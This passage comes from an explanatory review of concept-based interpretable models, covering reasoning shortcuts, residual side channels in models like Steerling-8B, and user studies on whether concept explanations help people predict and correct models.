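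*Prototypes* need fewer labels because the developer labels only a few examples of each concept. The model then assigns a new image to the concept whose examples have the most similar internal representations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes this method to avoid shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues report that it has been as effective as full labelling in the same tasks, but that it has also failed on BDD-OIA. The method's guarantee assumes that images of the same concept form separate clusters, which is more plausible for digits than for pedestrians in traffic.

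A second task helps if it distinguishes concepts that the first one confuses, but this is easy to misjudge. Marconato and colleagues claim that when the training set contains only the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, supplying both the sum and the product leaves only the correct reading. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 would also get the sums and products right, because neither depends on order. Training the network to predict which digit is larger as well would exclude the swap.

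*Reconstruction* requires the model to redraw the input from its concepts and some extra values for style, such as handwriting. This should stop the model from merging digits, but it can't stop it from permuting them. *Contrastive training* teaches the model to assign the same concepts to altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. When Bortolotti and colleagues added these methods and a term that spreads predictions over all values, neither the concepts nor the rules improved on the parity task, even with all three combined. Contrastive training did consistently reduce merging, but a model can keep all ten digits apart without learning which is which. Reconstruction is also impractical for street scenes, because redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the pedestrian from the background.

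An ensemble method called bears trains several encoders that all solve the task, encourages them to use different shortcuts, and averages their predictions. In the driving example, one encoder may read pedestrians as red lights while another reads red lights as pedestrians, but all agree on green lights. The average is therefore uncertain about exactly the concepts that the rule doesn't determine. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten encoders are enough. The ensemble's low digit score in the table above isn't necessarily a failure, because the method aims to reveal ambiguity and can't remove it.

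A single ordinary encoder has trouble expressing this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the digits can only be 0 and 1, and the input is a 1 followed by a 0. The parity rule can't distinguish the readings 1, 0 and 0, 1, so a model that reflects this ambiguity would give each a probability of 50%. But if the encoder treats the two digits as independent, giving each a 50% chance of being 1 also gives the readings 0, 0 and 1, 1 a probability of 25% each. Both have an even sum, so the probability of the correct answer, odd, falls to 50%. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, its uncertainty estimates are at least as good as those of bears, and it needs only one model. Developers can use such estimates to decide which concepts to label next.

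### What follows for symbolic layers

The parity task shows that a known rule and perfect answers don't guarantee semantic transparency. Whether a symbolic layer can still produce meaningless concepts under these conditions depends on the rule. If the question were "Is the first digit larger than the second?", the answer would still be only yes or no, but a shared encoder that answered correctly for all pairs would have to give the ten digits ten values in increasing order, and only the correct reading does that.

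The weighted sum in the braking model left room for the same kind of confusion, so the ambiguity does not come from using logic. With an explicit rule, however, developers can look for the ambiguity before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides software for this, which can estimate the number of shortcuts in a task. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule and its training examples. A task fails one of its tests if swapping two concept values in a valid solution produces another valid solution. Parity fails because one can swap 2 and 4. Passing this test does not rule out shortcuts, so the paper also offers a procedure that checks whether the correct reading is the only one.

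The result also doesn't apply directly to models trained with concept labels, such as the bird classifier. Labels remove much of the ambiguity, although a supervised concept can still rely on the wrong evidence. Under the assumptions of the count, ten labelled images, one for each digit, would be enough to expose any of the 19,531,249 wrong relabellings. For street scenes, such a small set of labels would not be enough unless the encoder processes each object separately. Marconato and colleagues point out that a flexible network that sees the whole scene can learn the right concepts for the combinations people have labelled and still get them wrong for others.

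## Language models with concepts inside and routes around them

Even concepts that match their names perfectly may not contain enough information to answer the question, as with the 40 concepts of PartImageNet. The problem is worse for language models, which predict *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Knowing that a passage is about dogs and playing outdoors doesn't settle whether "the dog chased the" continues with "ball", "cat" or "red". So designers often add a side channel, a route around the named concepts.

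In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues describe what a model without a side channel loses:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; X).

The concepts C can't contain more information about the answer Y than the input X does, because the model computes them from the input. The prediction Ŷ can't contain more than the concepts do, and it contains less if the task predictor has the wrong form, such as a linear layer for an "exactly one of two" rule. A side channel can make up for the information lost at both steps.

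### A residual in the braking model

The simplest side channel is a number added to the score:

score = F(concepts) + r(input).

F is the readable concept part, and r is the residual, which a neural network computes directly from the input. The table adds invented residuals to the first section's braking model, which brakes if the score is above zero.

| Situation at a green light | Concept part | Residual | Score | Does the car brake? |
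|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fallen tree blocks the road | −1 | +3 | 2 | yes |
| A pedestrian is crossing | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| A pedestrian is crossing in the rain | 1 | −3 | −2 | no |

In the first row, none of the three concepts covers fallen trees, which is why an engineer might want a residual. In the last row, every concept value is correct and the readable formula says to brake, but the car keeps driving.

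An engineer could prevent this by keeping the residual strictly between −1 and 1. With hard concepts, every score in the braking table is at least 1 away from zero, so the residual could never change a decision. But then the car wouldn't brake for the tree either. A residual large enough to correct the concept part's mistakes can also override it when it is right.

### Measuring reliance on a side channel

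Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how often a side channel changes the answer. They run the model twice on each input, once normally and once in *bottleneck mode*, where they replace the side channel's output with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The *sidechannel independence score* is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer. If switching off the side channel changes 120 of 1,000 answers, the score is 88%.

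They also give a formula for the uncertainty of a score measured on a sample. For a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, they state a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the formula gives about 56% to 64%.

The score is easy to understand, but it needs a baseline, because two runs that each independently answered "yes" to a random 90% of inputs would agree 82% of the time. The score also doesn't measure changes in confidence, so a side channel that raises the probability of braking from 51% to 99% doesn't lower the score.

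An older measure, the *completeness score*, divides the information about the answer in the concepts by the information about it in the concepts and the input together. Debot and Marra point out that this score can be perfect for a model that ignores its concepts. Suppose a linear layer puts all its weight on one unnamed neuron, which a network computes from information the concepts also contain. The score is perfect, but a person who reads the layer learns only that the answer depends on that neuron.

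They tested five designs, including concept embeddings, the Deep Concept Reasoner and the Memory Reasoner. In the last two, the side channel is the network that writes or selects the rule. The tasks were digit addition, for which the concepts are sufficient, and predicting attributes such as "young" from other attributes of celebrity photographs, for which the concepts are insufficient.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. They did so even for digit addition with a neural network as the task predictor, which could have computed the sum from the digits alone. Some of the disagreement between the two runs may instead have arisen because these models never received the average side-channel value during training.

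Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between the two runs. With this penalty, models that used a neural network as the task predictor learned digit addition accurately while hardly using the side channel. But models with a linear bottleneck mode were accurate only if they depended on the side channel, and very inaccurate otherwise.

A simple last layer can make a model depend on unnamed information even when its list of concepts is complete. For example, a linear layer can't compute "exactly one of two" from the two concepts, but the side channel can supply one neuron for "the first but not the second" and another for "the second but not the first", which the linear layer then only has to add. The Memory Reasoner had similar trouble with addition, although its rules could in principle express it. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly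 accurate and independent of its side channel.

On the celebrity photographs, greatly reducing reliance on unnamed neurons lowered accuracy, but a smaller reduction barely affected it. For a linear predictor, the highest accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty shifted many of the largest weights for "young" from unnamed neurons to concepts such as "gray hair". Models trained with the penalty also responded better to concept interventions.

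### How Steerling-8B divides its predictions

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, with eight billion parameters, is the largest public concept-based language model. The developer's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it produces to the input, human-understandable concepts and training data. The model generates text in blocks, filling in several masked tokens at a time instead of always writing from left to right.

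The developer's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes how the concepts enter. An ordinary language model summarises the context in a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and computes a score for each possible token from it. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

The known part covers about 33,000 named concepts. The model multiplies each concept's vector by the concept's predicted probability and adds up the results. The unknown part works the same way for about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting both parts. Because the last layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

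The three parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state, even if the concepts are meaningless, because the residual is defined as the remainder. One could split the hidden state of any trained language model in the same way. The technical report warns that if the residual accounts for most of the prediction, the split is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

Guide Labs therefore tries to keep the residual small. During training, the model randomly drops it at times, and the unknown concepts are trained to reproduce whatever the known ones miss. A penalty also discourages overlap between known and unknown concepts. On its software page, Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term".

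To check this, the technical report adds up the absolute sizes of the three contributions and calculates the share that comes from known and unknown concepts together, called the *concept contribution*. If the known concepts contribute 0.2 to a token's score, the unknown ones 3.0 and the residual 0.3, the measure is 91%, although the known concepts account for only 6%. Contributions can also cancel out. If the known concepts contribute +5, the unknown ones −5 and the residual +1, the measure is again 91%, but the total is 1, the same as the residual alone.

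The names of the known concepts are uncertain too. An automated system labelled the training text in chunks, without marking which token expresses a concept. The model uses its probabilities for each token to calculate the chance that the concept appears at least once in the chunk. A hundred tokens with a probability of 1% each give the chunk a probability of 63%, so the model can match a chunk's label without locating the concept. When Guide Labs checked the labels, it counted a label as successful if the concept was at least minimally present in the chunk.

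### The 500 concepts that matter most

Barbiero and colleagues tested how many of Steerling-8B's supervised concepts its predictions depend on. They considered very small changes to the input's internal representation and calculated a violation score. The score is 0 if every change that affects the prediction also affects at least one concept, and 1 if the concepts and the prediction respond to entirely unrelated changes. For comparison, they tested Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, using its written step-by-step reasoning in place of concepts. Its score was above 0.8, so its predictions depended largely on information outside the written reasoning.

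For Steerling-8B, Barbiero and colleagues used the hidden state as a stand-in for the prediction, since a linear layer connects the two. They ranked the supervised concepts by how strongly the model activated them and calculated the score for the top K. The score fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the supervised ones. They conclude that the predictions depend almost entirely on these 500.

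Barbiero and colleagues also switched off all but the 16 most active concepts. The score for K concepts then followed √(1 − K/16), which is 0.5 for 12 concepts and zero for 16, as expected if exactly 16 concepts determine the output. However, the model's predictions became worse. The researchers present this as a demonstration and don't recommend using the model this way. They acknowledge that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect directly.

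The result for 500 concepts is better evidence of how many named concepts the model needs than of how much of a prediction they explain. Barbiero and colleagues excluded the 101,000 unsupervised concepts from the calculation, so the score doesn't show how much the supervised and unsupervised parts each contribute.

The score can also be low even if the concepts don't have the right meanings. If the hidden state consisted of two numbers, any two independent measurements of it would determine both numbers, and therefore the prediction, whatever the measurements were called. Hundreds of exact concept values can do something similar for a larger hidden state. A user who reads "sports: yes" doesn't have those exact values and may not be able to predict the next token.

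### Isolation and consistency

A residual can weaken the concept part during training as well as overrule it afterwards. Suppose the car should brake and the model gives braking a probability of 50%. In ordinary logistic regression, the weight on "pedestrian crossing" changes in proportion to the error, which is 0.5. If a fast-learning residual has already raised the probability to 98%, the error is 0.02 and the weight changes 25 times more slowly. Barbiero and colleagues describe the same effect in a model that recognises apples by their texture and so stops learning from the concepts "round" and "size".

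They propose *isolation* to prevent this. Isolation requires that training the full model and then removing the residual give the same result as training the concept part alone. To achieve this, the concept part learns from its own errors, while the residual learns to correct the concept part's output. Training blocks updates from the residual to the concept part. Another way is to finish training the concept part before adding the residual.

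Isolation protects the concept part but doesn't make the full model rely on it. When Debot and Marra tested a similar arrangement on the celebrity photographs, with a concept part that learned from its own errors, the independence score rose only slightly.

Barbiero and colleagues' other requirement is *consistency*, which means that intervening on a concept must change the score by the same amount whether the residual is on or off. An additive residual meets this requirement if it doesn't depend on the concept values that people change.

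The same change in the score can still lead to different decisions. Suppose the encoder misses a pedestrian at a green light, so the concept part is −1, and a passenger corrects the mistake. If the scores are log-odds, the correction has the following effect.

| | Score before | Score after | Probability of braking before | Probability of braking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | −1 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
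| Residual of −3 | −4 | −2 | 2% | 12% |

The correction adds 2 in both cases, as consistency requires, but with the residual the car still drives on.

### Small models trained on stories

To compare these designs, Barbiero and colleagues trained five small language models on text based on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The models have the same basic network and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Four of them use 623 concepts, which an automated pipeline extracted from the text. These four have a linear last layer, trained on the labelled concepts rather than the predicted ones to prevent leakage within the concept values.

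They measured *perplexity*, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. They also changed concept values and measured the average effect on next-token probabilities.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque language model | 4.21 million | baseline | – |
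| Concepts only | 4.92 million | more than 10 times the baseline | baseline |
| Unconstrained residual | 9.78 million | within a small factor of the opaque model | about a third of the concept-only effect |
| Design like Steerling-8B | 6.07 million | within a small factor of the opaque model | weakest of the four |
| Isolated residual | 6.02 million | lowest of the four concept models | about twice that of the unconstrained residual |

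Ten times the perplexity means that the concept-only model typically gives the correct token a tenth of the probability that the opaque model does. Over a sentence of 20 tokens, the difference multiplies to a factor of 10²⁰. The concept-only model has more parameters than the opaque one, so its size doesn't explain the gap.

All four concept models predicted the concept labels accurately, so adding a residual didn't make the concepts less accurate. Its main effect was on how much the concepts influenced the next token. An unconstrained residual removed about two thirds of that influence, while the isolated residual preserved much more of it. In the isolated model, changing a concept had the same effect with the residual on or off, as consistency requires.

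That effect was still only about two thirds as large as the concept-only model's. Perfect isolation should have produced the same concept part as training without a residual, so either the isolation was incomplete or the two models differed in some other way.

Barbiero and colleagues also changed groups of related concepts together and measured the total probability of the tokens associated with each group. In the concept-only and isolated models, setting a group to 1 instead of 0 more than doubled this probability. The Steerling-like model showed the sharpest contrast, from almost zero to about the same level as the concept-only model, although it had the weakest average effect in the table. Its results aren't directly comparable with the others because the researchers added the concepts' vectors to early layers instead of changing the concept values at the end.

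They attribute the isolated model's lower perplexity to its freer residual, which can reuse information about the known concepts without affecting how the concept part learns. The Steerling-like design discourages overlap with those concepts, which limits what its side channel can represent. Debot and Marra earlier made the related argument that removing concept information from a side channel can reduce accuracy and doesn't stop the model from relying on other, unnamed information.

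### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They also write that their language models match equivalent opaque ones without compromising interpretability.

Some of the trade-off comes from poor design. The isolated model had lower perplexity than the model with an unconstrained residual, and its concepts had about twice the influence, so leaving the residual unconstrained reduced the concepts' influence without improving accuracy. Debot and Marra's results for digit addition also support this. A model can be accurate without using its side channel when the concepts are sufficient and the task predictor can express the right rule.

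But design can't remove the trade-off when the concepts are incomplete. By Barbiero and colleagues' inequality, a prediction based only on the concepts can't contain more information about the answer than the concepts do. In their experiment, the isolated model with its residual switched off has a perplexity similar to the concept-only model's and more than ten times the opaque model's. Most of this gap disappears only when the residual, which has no named meaning, is switched on.

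The full model also seems to fail the concept-prediction dependency premise, because two passages with identical concept values can lead to different next tokens if their residuals differ. But Barbiero and colleagues mark the isolated model as satisfying the premise in their comparison of methods. This is correct for the concept part, which users can extract and study separately, but that part alone does not achieve the low perplexity.

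One system can therefore contain both an interpretable model and a more accurate model built on top of it. A developer can compare the two answers and treat a disagreement as a warning. But disagreements would probably be common in language, where the concept part alone performs so much worse. The independence score could measure how common they are, but Debot and Marra tested only image tasks.

Steerling-8B is stronger evidence that a large model can use concepts and still perform well. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. Smaller experiments in the same report indicate that the performance loss from adding the concept module doesn't grow with scale. But the model also used its unknown concepts and the residual in these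 tests, so the results don't show how well it would perform with only the named concepts.

Developers could narrow the gap by naming more of the missing information, but a longer list of concepts makes the task predictor harder to follow. With 623 concepts and 2,000 tokens, the small models' linear layer already has about 1.2 million concept weights. Steerling-8B has 33,000 named concepts and a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens, so it has about 3.3 billion separate effects of a concept on a token. The formula is still a sum, and a user can look up the largest contributions to any one token, but nobody could learn enough of these effects to predict what the model will write.

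## What people can do with a concept-based model

Nobody could forecast a language model from 3.3 billion separate effects, since people struggle even with a weighted sum of eight terms. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either eight inputs or just two, floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. With one exception, all versions predicted the same rounded prices for the apartments in the test, so the groups differed only in what they could see of the model.

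In the first two experiments, participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it, which directly tests functional transparency. Semantic transparency was hardly in question, because the inputs were plain facts about an apartment. Participants guessed most accurately when they saw two coefficients and least accurately when they saw eight, which was worse even than seeing no coefficients and having only the model's earlier predictions to go by. The eight-term sum can be worked out exactly with a calculator, but participants apparently made quick estimates instead.

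Being able to predict the model's prices didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, those who saw two coefficients followed the model no more closely than those who saw a black box with eight inputs, although most would have done better by accepting its predictions. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

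Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients overloaded participants with information. In a later experiment they pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients nearly disappeared. The coefficients may also have failed to help because they show only what the formula contains, and the fault was that it left out the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms.

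### How many concepts people can use

A person using a concept-based model also has to check its inputs. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to tick which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. A computer multiplied their ticks by the concepts' weights and displayed scores for four possible scene types. Participants then chose the type they thought a neural network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each type instead of concepts. The weights came from a logistic regression fitted to imitate the finished network, so the results concern weighted sums of concepts in general, not bottleneck models specifically.

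| What people saw | Share of the concepts present that they found | Median time per photograph | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column is based on the scene type that scored highest on the participant's own ticks. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct ticks lead to the network's answer, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Because a computer did the arithmetic, the missing 35 percentage points come from differences between what participants saw in the picture and what the dataset's labels record. The result mainly tests semantic transparency, and it suggests that even everyday names like "armchair"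 leave a good deal of room for error.

Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing how often explanations of each size were correct. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts got 82% of the choices, and those with 64 got 6%. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. That limit is based on preference, and the number people can use well may be lower, since recognition fell by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts. Each additional concept took participants about 1.2 seconds. At that rate, checking the bird classifier's 112 concepts would take more than two minutes per photograph.

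### Phishing emails and sparrows

Predicting a model's outputs and recognising its concepts are useful only as means to other goals, such as making better decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concept models help people do this. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. The researchers expected the emails to be a familiar task with vague concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", and the sparrows to be an unfamiliar task with clearer ones, such as "striped chest".

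Both models had six concepts, three pointing to each class, and used logistic regression to predict the class from them. Bogani and colleagues kept the number of concepts low partly because of Ramaswamy and colleagues' results. They assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no help, the model's label only, the label with the detected concepts, or the label with concepts that the participant could switch on and off to see whether the label changed. Each participant classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right about eight of them. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

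| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83 | 83 |

For emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none and did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, both concept conditions were significantly better than no help, while the label alone was not. The direct comparisons between the concept conditions and the label were not significant either, so the results don't establish that concepts help more than the label does. Anyone who copied the model's label every time would have scored 80%, only about three points below the best groups.

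Explanations should be most useful when the model is wrong. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label, a significant difference. Those who saw the concepts did about as well as people without help. The sparrow study didn't reproduce this benefit. Its averages imply that when the model was wrong, about 50% of decisions were right with fixed concepts and 55% with the label alone, which was not a significant difference.

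Some of the benefit for sparrows may have come from the instructions rather than the model. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the concept groups' instructions also listed the six features and the species each one indicates. A person could use that list to identify sparrows while ignoring the model's output. A group that got the list but not the model's concepts would have shown how much of the gain came from the list.

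### The people who changed concepts

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). The others mostly used the feature as intended. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the concepts that differed from the recorded value and 5% of those that matched it. In the email study, the figures were 22% and 9%.

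Changing concepts was associated with better decisions only for sparrows. Participants were right on 88% of the sparrow photographs for which they changed at least one concept and on 79% of the others. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed a concept, the accuracy of the group that could change concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79% (p = .049).

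This comparison is open to *self-selection*, because people who try out the controls may be more careful to begin with. The published averages imply that the excluded participants scored about 77%, while the group with fixed concepts scored 82%. Both had seen the same concepts, so the excluded participants were probably less attentive or less able than average. The label-only group surely contained such people too, but nobody removed them.

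Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, since the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for emails. Their supplementary analyses make this reply less convincing, because the exclusion had a smaller but clear effect for emails too. For emails, it raised the group's odds of a correct decision from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds without help, and for sparrows from 1.98 to 2.69 times. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the full groups, 83% against 79%, and that difference was not significant.

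Apart from how clear the concepts were, corrections could also help more with sparrows because they had a larger effect on the model's accuracy. On test data, using the recorded concept values raised accuracy from 81% to 100% for the sparrow model, but only from 92% to 93% for the email model. A participant who corrected every concept in an email would therefore usually have seen the same label as before.

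Overall trust scores on an eight-item questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups in either study. After the same exclusion, people who had changed concepts agreed less than the label-only group with one item, that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user". On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group. Seeing the model's mistakes may have made them more sceptical, but the statement was true by the study's figures, since the model was right 80% of the time and unaided participants 73% to 76%.

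### Which transparency the two studies test

Bogani and colleagues measured decisions, which depend on both kinds of transparency and on other things. The pattern of corrections is evidence about semantic transparency, because if people change a concept mainly when it is wrong, they must understand its name roughly as the labellers did. Two of the researchers also labelled the items by hand. Before discussing their disagreements, they gave the same value for 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. No encoder can match what everyone means by "operational tone" if two people who know the definition disagree on a quarter of such cases.

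The displayed names also differed from the ones used in training. To make the sparrow concepts easier to understand, the researchers showed "brown crown" as "crested head", which they explained to participants as a small tuft of feathers, and "buff nape" as "warm-coloured eyebrow". But "brown crown" refers to the colour of the top of the head, and the nape is the back of the neck. A participant who looked for a tuft was checking for something the encoder had never learned to detect. Relabelling made the concepts less semantically transparent, even though the study used only six.

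The study did not really test functional transparency, because participants did not have to predict the model's label. Functional transparency would also have been hard to achieve. Participants learned which class each concept pointed to, but not its weight. They saw each concept as on or off, while the logistic regression used the strength of the detection. The instructions warned that the same combination of detected features could lead to different classifications, so a person who sees only the boxes cannot always predict the label, however well they understand the formula.

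### Dermatologists and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier, smaller studies of the same question. In one, 104 people in groups of 13 played blackjack with advice from a concept model, which recognised concepts such as the total value of the player's cards and then recommended a move. Showing people the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The improvement was significant when the results for both models were combined (p = .042). Letting people change the concepts brought no significant gain.

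The result is tentative because the groups were so small. It doesn't mean that people used the advice well, since the accurate model chose the recommended move 98.9% of the time on its test data. Bogani and colleagues also object that participants had to set yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider, which made intermediate values hard to interpret.

In the other study, 12 dermatology doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a 22-concept model that got seven of the ten right. When participants changed no concepts, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. When they changed some, they agreed with its first answer 66% of the time, close to its accuracy. But participants presumably change concepts when they already doubt the answer, so the changes may not have caused the lower agreement. Also, agreeing with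 the model 70% of the time shows well-judged trust only if participants agree with it in the cases where it is right.

Furby and colleagues' most informative result is that people's changes often made the concept values more accurate without making the model's answer more accurate. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the answer. The researchers conclude that the models weighed concepts differently than people do. Users couldn't inspect the task predictor, a small neural network, and could explore it only by moving sliders. The study therefore comes closer than Bogani and colleagues' to testing functional transparency, and its results suggest that this transparency was low. However, participants in neither study had to make a forecast.

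Participants' ratings would not have shown this. On a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations, blackjack players who had the accurate model but no explanations averaged 0.74 out of 1, and the groups that saw concepts averaged between 0.74 and 0.78.

### No direct comparison with trees or additive models

Bogani and colleagues' review of earlier user studies mentions no experiment that compares concept models with decision trees or additive models, and there doesn't seem to be one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments come closest among studies of the other designs, since they used an ordinary linear model on recorded inputs, but they included no concept model. Claims that one of these designs is easier for people to use than another therefore rest on formal arguments or intuition.

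The sparrow task would suit such an experiment. Its two species differ on all six recorded concepts, so a tree on correct concepts needs only one question, such as whether the chest is striped. People could surely predict that tree's output more easily than that of a sum of six weights. But an error in the one concept the tree uses would reverse its answer, while the sum could often still be right. Nobody has measured whether ease of prediction or tolerance of such errors matters more to people deciding whether to believe the model. With yes-or-no concepts, an additive model would be equivalent to the sum.

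### Does transparency need user studies?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that interpretability should be "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's intuition". They think it can't be measured directly, so researchers can only vary features of a model, such as its number of inputs, and observe what people can then do.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues want to determine by calculation, rather than by user studies, whether a model meets a given set of premises. They would still use user studies for choosing the premises, deciding how to present a model's behaviour, and testing claims that people can predict how it will behave on new inputs.

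There is a good case for answering some questions through formal analysis of the model. For example, a study with ten trials per participant could easily miss whether the model's answer can change while every concept stays the same. Users' good decisions also don't show that a model is transparent. People who saw only a label did nearly as well on the emails as people who saw concepts, even though the label contained no information about how the model worked.

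But the experiments also show that the formal question leaves much unspecified. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model that computes "exactly one of two", which is interpretable to a researcher who can reason with bent lines but not to a student who can reason only with straight ones. Their January 2026 paper takes as given the class of functions each user can reason with, and concludes that the user can predict any model in that class. If the class is linear functions, the apartment experiments contradict that conclusion, because people forecast the two-term model well but not the eight-term model, and both are linear. The later version of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the user has limited time and computing power, but finding those limits still takes experiments with people.

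Concept alignment has a similar gap. It is defined by how the model's scores compare with the user's own, so checking it requires data about what users mean by a concept. Labels can supply this data without a full user study, but as the email concepts show, a model aligned with one careful reader may not be aligned with another.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises another objection, that the formal approach doesn't explain how breaking one of its conditions leads to a concrete failure. The paper also warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook whatever structure in a model doesn't fit human-friendly conditions. An experiment could address the first point by giving people two models that differ in a single premise, such as whether there is a hidden side channel, and counting their wrong forecasts about each, but none of the studies described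 here does this.
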